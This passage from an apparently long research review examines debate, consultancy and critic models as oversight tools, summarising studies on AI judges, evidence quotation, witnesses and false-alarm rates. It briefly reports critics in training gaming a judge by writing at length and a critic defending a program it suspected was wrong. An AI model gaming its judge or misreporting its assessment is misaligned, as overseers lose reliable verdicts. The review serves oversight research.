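These models are all several generations old, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between debate and consultancy remains more useful, partly because it shows that the amount of quotation cannot explain the results. Human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters and revealed more of the story on average (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges made more mistakes.

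### What a verified quotation establishes

Verifying a quotation confirms only that the words appear in the text. The speaker may not have meant them, they may not be typical of the text, and they may not support the conclusion drawn from them.

Michael and colleagues print a debate in which an exact quotation seems to prove a wrong answer. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents, and the debate is about why. The wrong answer is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater defending it quoted what Pashkov told the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." But Pashkov is deceiving the Cubans, whom he wants as scapegoats for his own plans.

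After the first round, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer, partly because the judge had overlooked that the other side's quotations also mentioned arms. The honest debater then found a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, where the authorities will find it. By the end, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant used the same line about disturbances to defend the wrong answer. Nobody was there to bring up the invoice, and that judge got the question wrong.

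An opponent's failure to find a counter-quotation can be stronger evidence for a judge than an advocate's quotation. Suppose a skilled advocate can find a quotation that seems to support 95% of true answers and 80% of false ones (all numbers here are invented). The likelihood ratio of such a quotation is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a judge's confidence in the answer from 50% to only 54%. Suppose also that an opponent could find a damaging counter-quotation for 70% of false answers and 10% of true ones. If the opponent finds none, the likelihood ratio of that failure is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the judge should now be about 78% confident.

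A critic that chooses its own evidence pointer is in the consultant's position, unless someone searches for the evidence that its falsification condition names.

Showing a judge passages from both sides does not always solve the problem either. *Cherry-pick Override* tests AI judges on claims such as "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen. The evidence for that claim included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three AI judges saw both and answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%, although it could have answered "conflicting". The panel took a side on 28 of 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, and four newer judges working alone did so on 21% to 48% of them. Nobody has independently checked those labels, so some of the judges' choices may have been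 reasonable.

### When the honest side picks the wrong passage

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' main test gave 953 verdicts, of which 161 were wrong. The researchers read all 161 and recorded what had contributed to each mistake. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line that would have proved the point or repeating one the judge had already seen. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation at all. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, by contrast, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

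Mistakes in the 2023 experiment had the same two leading causes, at 46% of mistaken debates and 52% of mistaken consultancies, though there were only about two dozen mistakes in each format. Even competitive debaters with access to the whole story often failed to use its best evidence. An honest critic can therefore reach the right verdict and still point to evidence that doesn't show the verdict is right.

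To separate the benefit of quotations from that of the arguments around them, Khan and colleagues also gave an AI judge transcripts with quotations only, arguments only, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, which made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to lie. It was most accurate with quotations alone, in both debate and consultancy, so adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for using evidence pointers. If this result holds for critics, a developer choosing between a longer explanation and a more exact pointer should prefer the pointer.

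Later work suggests that having an opponent also encourages models to quote. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model to win debates about stories the judge could not read, and a second copy to persuade the judge as a consultant, with no opponent. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. The consultant quoted 70% less after training, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the text it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Its training did not make the judge more accurate.

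### Showing an AI judge a tenth of the source

Debaters pick passages to help them win. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work at the company Hosho, removed that complication by changing only the material the AI judge could see. They kept the judge, its prompt and the scoring the same. They used seven public datasets in which people or programs had already identified the errors, covering tasks such as question answering, news summaries and translation.

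In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. This reply can't be checked without the passages, and a judge given only the reply flagged no errors in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

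The same thing happened across 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the three judges' scores without the document differed by at most 0.022. A model that had memorised more of the relevant facts might do better without the document, and Kumar and colleagues accept that three judges cannot establish a general limit.

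They then used 166 answers to test how much of the source the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, needed. They counted a complaint if it appeared in any of three runs, which increases the number of false alarms.

| What the judge received | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the source) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
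| The whole source with numbered sentences, and an instruction to cite one for each complaint | about 92% | 2.88 |

A judge given only selected sentences, about a tenth of the source, found nearly as many errors as a judge given all of it. When the researchers supplied everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. Still, the excerpt failed the test the researchers had set in advance, because it led to more false alarms than the whole source did. One likely reason is that a judge who sees only an excerpt can wrongly conclude that evidence left out of it does not exist.

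The last row comes closest to testing the evidence pointer itself, because the judge had the whole source both with and without the requirement to cite. When the judge had to cite, it raised 14% fewer false alarms and found almost as many errors. But the researchers introduced numbered sentences and required citations at the same time, so either change could have caused the improvement. They also ran this comparison only once, on one dataset.

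Giving the judge the right passage matters more than limiting the amount of text. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the true source reduced the share of errors found by only two to five percentage points. When the judge instead received a source from a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. Even accurate material could mislead the judge. On news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary to the original article raised the share of good sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%, apparently because it flagged anything the human summary had left out. But on questions with a single right answer, giving the judge that answer helped.

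Selecting the relevant evidence for the judge in advance also failed to help with summaries of long documents, slightly lowering balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680. Giving the judge the whole source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

Missing information did more damage when an AI system acted on the judge's complaints. In a test of instruction following, the system's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After revising on the advice of a judge that had seen neither the task nor the requirements, it met 70%. It met 88% with advice from a judge that had seen both, and 87% when the researchers simply told it to revise. In a follow-up test, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and its advice still lowered the result by eight points.

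Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard the researchers had set. Fifty results went in the predicted direction, 18 went the opposite way, and 13 showed no effect. The results supported the broad prediction that judges do better with the source, but not most of the exact quantities the researchers derived from cybernetics, the theory of control systems. The researchers deserve credit for publishing this record, but the predictions were in a private repository when the paper came out, so outsiders could not confirm when they were written.

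The figures for errors found also depend on a small language model that decided whether each complaint matched an error marked by a person. With this method, on a larger sample from the same dataset, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. A method based on overlapping quotations showed no gain (95% without the source and 92% with it), because it gave credit to judges that quoted large parts of the answer without identifying the error. The results for the 1,100 claims do not have this problem, because the researchers compared each verdict directly with a human label.

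### Access to information or better judgment?

Comparing a judge who sees a debate with one who gets no help exaggerates how much debate improves judgment. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that when the text is hidden, the unaided judge also has less information. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the same AI judge was right 48% of the time with no text and 92.5% of the time with the whole story, so the difference came from access to the story. Debate closed about 60% of that gap.

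Consultancy is a fairer comparison because it gives the judge a similar amount of text, but the result depends on how readily the judge accepts the consultant's answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in the 2024 experiment accepted it about 90% of the time. A judge that always accepted it would score exactly 50%, since half of the consultants defend the wrong answer. The AI judge scored 54% in consultancy, close to that level, so a weak baseline may explain much of debate's 22-point lead.

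Arnesen and colleagues trained a less gullible judge and separated the possible sources of the gain:

- With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the results, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants' speeches together, though neither consultant had seen the other's, accuracy was 75%.
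- In a debate, where each side could reply to the other, accuracy was 77%.

Seven of the nine points therefore came from letting the judge compare both sides' evidence. At most two came from rebuttal, and those may instead reflect differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. One-round debates, which leave no room for replies, were as accurate as two-round debates. But these debaters were small models that may have been bad at rebuttal. In *The Cool War*, a human debater's reply decided the case.

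Michael also said that DeepMind's tests on questions without a hidden text had found no benefit from debate. The evidence since then is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that debates about unfamiliar science and technology raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most AI judges had no comparable gain. The human judges may have learned facts from the debaters, so debates in which the judge sees the whole problem, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), are a better test of judgment.

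Most of the measured gain therefore comes from access to information, including evidence that one side would have preferred to leave out. A well-chosen pointer can help a person who has not read the source a lot, but that person should also want a passage chosen by someone with no stake in the verdict, or with a stake in the opposite verdict. For an AI judge that already has the source, the best available estimate of the benefit from pointers is a 14% reduction in false alarms, based on a single run.

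## When does a checkable objection help a judge?

In the debates about hidden stories, most of the measured gain came from giving the judge access to the text. If the judge can already see the whole task, a critic can help only by making the work easier to check. Experiments in this second setting test objections and witnesses, such as an input on which a program fails, but none required the critic to state a falsification condition.

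The early results were weak. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and texts hidden from the judge, with judges ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on the hidden texts, but elsewhere the result depended on the task.

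Even debate's advantage over consultancy may be overstated, because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A fairer baseline is open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own answer.

### Adding a critic to an answer the judge can see

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal used that baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. Their debates work as follows:

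1. A model called the proposer answers a question.
2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
3. Both speak in two rounds. Neither sees the other's speech from the same round.
4. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the answer is correct.

In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. The researchers also ran two shorter versions without speeches, in which the judge saw either only the answer or the answer and the critic's opening assessment.

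The tasks were 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and must predict a new grid exactly.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a verdict such as "incorrect" is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is how often the judge rightly gave that verdict, *b* is how often it wrongly gave it, and *c* is how often it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". About 74% of the programs by the larger Qwen proposer were correct, so a judge that accepted every program would have an accuracy of about 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

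The published error rates for that proposer and its judge show what a 14-point gain means in practice.

| Out of 100 programs | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and accepted | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Right, but rejected | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Wrong, but accepted | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Wrong, and rejected | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

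Ordinary accuracy rose by only about seven points, from 80.5% to 87.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong programs it had previously accepted. Accepting wrong programs is the error that matters most to developers who train models on verdicts, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to produce more like it.

The next table gives the results for all five pairings. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample.

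| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
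| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points in the last two pairings.

The gain does not seem to come from extra computation alone. On code, a second consultant with its own answer did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge, and it lowered the smaller judge's macro-F1 by almost six points.

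### Did the judges check, or copy?

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection, not just summarise it. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true of the proposer's model in all five pairings.

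The first condition has good support. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's macro-F1 was about 20 points higher than that of a judge that saw only the answer. The gap was about 16 points for Gemini and 12 for Opus, but less than one point for the smaller Qwen pairing. The gpt-oss critic scored about six points lower than its judge. These differences are calculated from the published error rates.

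These differences also raise a problem for the second condition. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would gain exactly the difference between their scores. When the judge saw only the critic's opening assessment, the gains were 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points on the three successful pairings. These are close enough to the differences that the scores can't show whether the judges checked anything.

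The evidence that judges check objections therefore rests on the rates in the last column of the table, which have weaknesses. Claude Opus, an AI model, labelled what the judge did in samples of transcripts, and no person verified its labels. Each rate comes from 51 to 89 transcripts. The drop for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error, but a lack of reasons in the critic's opening assessments may have contributed to it. In the one gpt-oss case printed in full, the opening assessment was the single word "disagree". The larger Qwen critic's printed assessment went through five test inputs. If those cases are typical, the gpt-oss judge often had nothing to check when it saw only the opening.

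Both conditions also held on the same three pairings and failed on the other two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that with five pairings, this is only a hypothesis.

### Rebuttals and prompts

Debate speeches added almost nothing. On the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the speeches changed 104 verdicts from "incorrect" to "correct" and 28 from "correct" to "incorrect", without improving macro-F1. With the Claude models, one critique without speeches cost about half as much as a full debate ($0.76 against $1.55 per puzzle). One independent critique is therefore better value for a developer who wants a single verdict.

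This result applies only to critics not trained to win. In early runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), critics in training quickly dominated by writing at length, which the judge favoured.

The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example, and name a specific failing input before rejecting a program. When the researchers removed these instructions, the larger Qwen pairing's gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because consultancy improved while debate scored about the same. Replacing the judge with a model as strong as the critic reduced the gain to 3.3 points. Making both changes reduced it to 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

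One judge did better without an instruction to find a failing input, perhaps because a judge that has to produce a counterexample may invent one. In one transcript, a judge rejected a correct program because a line would supposedly overwrite the wrong entry in a list, although the line above it prevented that. But removing the instruction made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it more often produced verdicts in the wrong format, so shorter instructions aren't always better.

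### The tree problem

Elasky and colleagues illustrate their findings with worked cases and print the full transcripts of three. Two of those transcripts contradict the paper's description of the case.

In the first case, a program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*. It must build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if that is impossible. A point's subtree size counts the point itself and everything below it. The sum is smallest when all the other points hang directly from the root. The root then has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 points have size 1, so the sum is 2*n* − 1. With three points, the smallest sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

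The proposer's program rejected only sums smaller than *n*. Given *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree whose sizes add up to 5 instead of 3. This input is a witness because anyone can confirm the error by adding three numbers.

A judge working without a critic traced the sample inputs and one easy case and accepted the program, but the judge in the debate rejected it. In the paper, Elasky and colleagues say the critic pointed out the lower bound and the judge constructed the failing input. In their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they say the critic did both.

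In the printed transcript, however, the critic agreed with the program. It had tried *n* = 2 and *s* = 2 and recorded a pass, although the only tree with two points has a sum of 3. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the correct bound and noticed that the program might be wrong, but it kept defending the program because it had instructions not to change its position. The judge traced *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 and marked both the program and the critic wrong. The judge may have got the idea from the critic's working, which appears in the transcript as part of its speech, but nobody presented the judge with an objection.

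### The objection about zero

The second case is meant to show a judge ignoring a correct objection. The program must find the fewest grid points to block so that no path of single steps leads from inside a circle of radius *n* to outside it. According to Elasky and colleagues, the program gave the wrong answer for *n* = 0 and the critic said so, but the judge dismissed the objection by inventing a special case that the code did not contain.

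The code in the transcript does contain the special case, and it correctly prints 1 for *n* = 0. The critic had misread the program as multiplying *n* by four, and the judge was right to reject the objection.

Even so, the program is wrong. It rounds the radius up to a power of two and multiplies by four, which gives the right answers for the three samples (4, 8 and 16). For a radius of 4 it prints 16, but the answer is 20. There are 20 separate pairs of neighbouring points with one point inside the circle and one outside, and each pair needs at least one blocked point. Neither the critic nor the judge tried that input. The judge tried a radius of 10, but it used the proposer's formula to calculate the expected answer and got 64, when 56 blocked points are enough.

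The judge mistakenly treated the program as correct after refuting the objection, though the program could still be wrong for another reason.

The third transcript does match its description. The Opus critic noticed that one quarter of a predicted grid was an exact copy of the input grid, which was not true of the example of the same size. It could not specify what the quarter should contain instead, so it dropped the point and agreed with the answer. The judge pursued the point, found that the input appeared exactly once in each example but twice in the prediction, and correctly rejected the answer. This is the closest the experiment comes to a working falsification condition, because the critic wrote down a reason its own verdict might be wrong and the judge checked it.

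The two mistaken descriptions make the checking rates harder to trust, since the case descriptions drew partly on the same AI-written reviews. They do not affect the macro-F1 results, which rely on hidden tests and exact grids.

### Claims that come with a witness

An objection without a witness the judge can check is little more than a second opinion. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic that saw only the problem and a proposed answer in effect had to solve the problem again. GPT-5.4's high-confidence rejections were right 78.4% of the time, so more than a fifth of them were of correct answers.

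Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a way of testing models around witnesses. They wanted to rank models on mathematics that people can no longer grade from start to finish. Each critique must contain a claim and a witness, which a verifier can check using only a short part of the answer. The verifier has a limited budget of effort and returns one of three decisions: upheld, rejected or unresolved. A critic can make three types of claim:

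- **Incorrectness:** the answer contains a specific error, shown for example by a counterexample.
- **Ill-posedness:** the question itself is defective, shown for example by two readings with different answers.
- **Obscurity:** nobody can check the answer within the budget, because it leaves out a step or uses an undefined symbol.

The third type is useful for verdicts such as "unsupported", which usually have no witness in the strict sense. A critic can at least point to where the missing step should be. That shows a gap in the argument, though the conclusion may still be true.

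An answer that survives is called "critique-resilient", which means only that these critics found no error that this verifier would uphold. Survival is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the critics are better at finding errors. Suppose that 70% of answers are right, and that the verifier never upholds a false claim of error. If critics expose 80% of the wrong answers, an answer that survives is right with probability 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 92%. If they expose only 20%, the probability is about 74%, only slightly above the original 70%.

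Marro and colleagues had eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, write one question each in 44 areas of mathematics. Each model also had to answer its own questions, and the researchers dropped a question if another model successfully critiqued the question or that answer. The other seven models then attempted each question, which produced 2,464 answers. The model that wrote a question could accept or attack each answer, and a panel of models ruled on each attack. When the panel was not unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided, which took about 90 hours in total.

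The resulting ranking largely agreed with the models' results on three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Scores from some of the questions predicted the winner on the rest 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. Roughly ordering models is fairly easy when they are as far apart in ability as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2.

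When the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with any one of the models, even GPT-3.5, which could answer few of the questions itself, the ranking hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.98). This supports the idea that someone can check a specific claim about work they could not have done. But adjudicators can agree on a ranking of eight models and still disagree on individual claims, and the human adjudicators were allowed to use language models.

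The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to look for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other. It found 160 among 3,779 pairs, or about 4%. At least one answer in each of those 160 pairs must be wrong, although no critic had proved it. The share of contradictory pairs was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. Two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the number of undetected errors could be higher.

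*ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an AI system for open mathematical problems, gives examples of both kinds of mistake. On one problem, the system's critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because the proof relied on a technical claim that the cited papers did not prove. On another, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered correct but in need of minor revisions. When the developers later gave the first proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it recommended only minor revisions, and it recognised how serious the gap was only after seeing a human solution.

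### A witness needs a reliable standard

A failing test proves that a program is wrong only if the test is right. Elasky and colleagues used AI to help review BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and flagged problems in 57% of them. One task was to produce a series of dates that, according to its description, included both the first and last day. The range 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten dates, but the test required nine. A critic could truthfully report that a program that followed the description would fail that test.

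In their earlier experiments on this dataset, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the answers that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. The researchers blame the faulty tests and descriptions, and have since produced a corrected version of the dataset. When an AI critic points to a failed test as evidence, it should therefore also let the reader see what the test requires.

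Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a valid counterexample because the argument for it is flawed. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) includes a prompt that guards against this. Under the prompt, an AI reviewer must treat the derivation of a proposed counterexample as untrusted and recalculate the important quantities from the original definitions. The reviewer can't reject the counterexample just because its derivation is flawed, and can answer "inconclusive". The same rule would suit a judge reading a critic's objection.

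### Debates with nothing to run

Carro and colleagues found that human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) in debates about factual claims, where the judge has no code to trace and no counterexample to try. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides in three speeches of up to 100 words each. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The gain from debate counts against the idea that an objection must be checkable to help. However, people started below the 50% that guessing would give, because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic. They finished only modestly above 50%.

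The results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068), and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic, debate pushed it slightly further in the direction it already leaned. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. A model told to hold a belief may partly be playing a role, so this is weaker evidence than the results without instructions.

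The debates studied by Carro and colleagues differed from those studied by Elasky and colleagues in almost every respect, including the models, the tasks and whether debaters chose their own side. The two sets of results therefore don't establish that AI judges need something they can check, while people can also learn from plain argument. A fair test would use the same questions and judges, and vary only whether the objection included a witness.

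### From witnesses to falsification conditions

If a critic rejects a piece of work and has a witness, a falsification condition adds little. In the tree problem, the condition would be that the program prints "No" for *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and running the program shows whether it does.

A falsification condition could add more when the critic accepts the work, since no witness can prove that a program is free of errors. The critic in the tree problem could have written that its verdict would be wrong if the program printed a tree for any sum between *n* and 2*n* − 2. It had worked out that bound but then argued for accepting the program anyway. Requiring a condition might have exposed the problem, though the critic could also have named an input it knew the program handled correctly. Elasky and colleagues suggest training critics to state which premise would change the verdict, but they did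 not test this.

A falsification condition also gives the judge more work than a witness does, because someone has to look for the evidence it describes. If the gpt-oss judge seldom checked even the objections in front of it, it probably wouldn't search for evidence either. Developers who use such a judge would need software or a person to check the conditions.

Falsification conditions are easiest to test on code. Researchers could ask every critic that accepts a program to name the input most likely to prove its verdict wrong. They could then run the program on that input and count how many wrong programs this exposes compared with inputs chosen at random.

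## How often do critic models report faults that are not there?

A critic that objected to every answer would never miss an error, but its objections would not help anyone tell faulty answers from sound ones. The reliability of an objection depends on how often the critic flags sound work and on how much of the work is sound.

Suppose, using invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A critic catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 20% of the correct ones. A stricter format lowers these rates to 70% and 5%.

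| | Original critic | Stricter format |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers missed | 20 | 30 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |
| Share of objections that are right | 31% (80 of 260) | 61% (70 of 115) |

Sound answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the stricter format removes 135 false alarms but misses ten more errors. If half the answers were wrong, 80% of the original critic's objections would be correct. If only one in 100 were wrong, 4% would be. A critic therefore looks much better on a test set full of errors than it will in ordinary use. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 AI judges at the education company MagicSchool, where real failures had become so rare that false alarms would far outnumber them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

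Whether the stricter format is worth having depends on what a caught error saves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula that OpenAI uses to think about its code reviewer:

value of an objection = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking an objection takes ten minutes and each false alarm wastes another ten. The stricter format then saves 2,800 minutes, because it produces 145 fewer objections, 135 of them false alarms. It also catches ten fewer errors, so it is the better choice unless catching an error saves more than 280 minutes. Catching a security hole could easily save more time than that, but catching a clumsy sentence would not.

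### From flawed summaries to planted bugs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained early critic models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. The models also learned to predict whether a summary had any flaws, and a developer could use that prediction to decide when to ask for a critique. When asked for one, however, the model had to find fault even with a perfect summary.

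In the main experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with the help of eight model-written critiques. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, and asked the writer to judge the resulting critiques. People with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without.

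The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without, but there were more critiques with help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. They trained it as follows:

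1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares several critiques of the code, rating each from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it caught the planted bug, whether it contains a nitpick, and whether it contains a "fake problem".
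3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

When CriticGPT reviews new code, a search procedure generates 28 samples and picks the one with the highest value of this sum:

reward-model score + (length modifier × number of highlighted passages)

The search adds the length modifier, multiplied by the number of highlights, to each critique's score, so a higher modifier favours longer critiques. In an invented example, one critique has two highlights and a score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. The short critique ranks higher with a modifier of 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but the long one ranks higher with a modifier of 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). CriticGPT's standard setting produced four highlights on average.

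In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), McAleese and colleagues reported that longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more, and they found no setting that avoided this trade-off. On bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, yet CriticGPT invented problems much more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT invented problems less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people working without it. The researchers called the remaining rate of nitpicks and invented bugs "still quite high" and reported that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about a bug that did not exist.

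These false-alarm ratings are also weaker evidence, because contractors agreed much less often on whether a critique contained a nitpick than on whether it had caught a known bug.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who rechecked the answer using the critique found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor who rated such answers without a critique found one in 6%. The critic had clearly found some real faults, but in about three-quarters of the answers it flagged, the reviewer found no serious one.

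Every CriticGPT comment quotes the passage it criticises, which is already a kind of evidence pointer. In one printed example, CriticGPT reviews a short encryption program. One comment correctly says that the program ignores a tag that would reveal tampering. Another says that the program imports a library called pycryptodome under the wrong name. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in the example is invented, but don't say which. It is probably the one about the name, since pycryptodome does install under the name the program uses. The quoted line is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the name is right. A falsification condition such as "the library's documentation gives this name" would have shown the reader where to check.

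### False-alarm rates in 2025 and 2026

Newer critics raise far fewer false alarms on some kinds of work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), AI reviewers that gave only a verdict rejected 3.7% of correct programs. This rate was calculated after people had resolved disputes about which programs were correct.

*RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models would point out false premises in requests for recommendations. The models criticised valid requests in only 24 of 4,400 responses (0.55%), but they also missed about half of the false premises.

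In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel examined the complaints that AI reviewers made about 30 clean research papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The panel judged that 2.8% to 4.0% of the complaints from a specialised reviewing system were clearly false, compared with 3.4% to 22.7% of those from single models with a structured prompt. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints in each field.

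A critic's severity ratings are a poor guide to which of its findings are real. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewing another model's work rated 70% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 55% of their false alarms. Some of the false alarms may have been real faults, because the scoring counted a correct report of an older defect as false. In nearly one in ten false alarms, the reviewer had apparently relied on its training data instead of the work, most often when it claimed that a tool or feature did not exist.

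Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's code reviewer caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines. They also chose to let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers bypass a tool that raises too many. Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The other 47.3% can't all be counted as false alarms, because an engineer can ignore a correct comment that isn't worth acting on.

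### Right verdict, wrong fault

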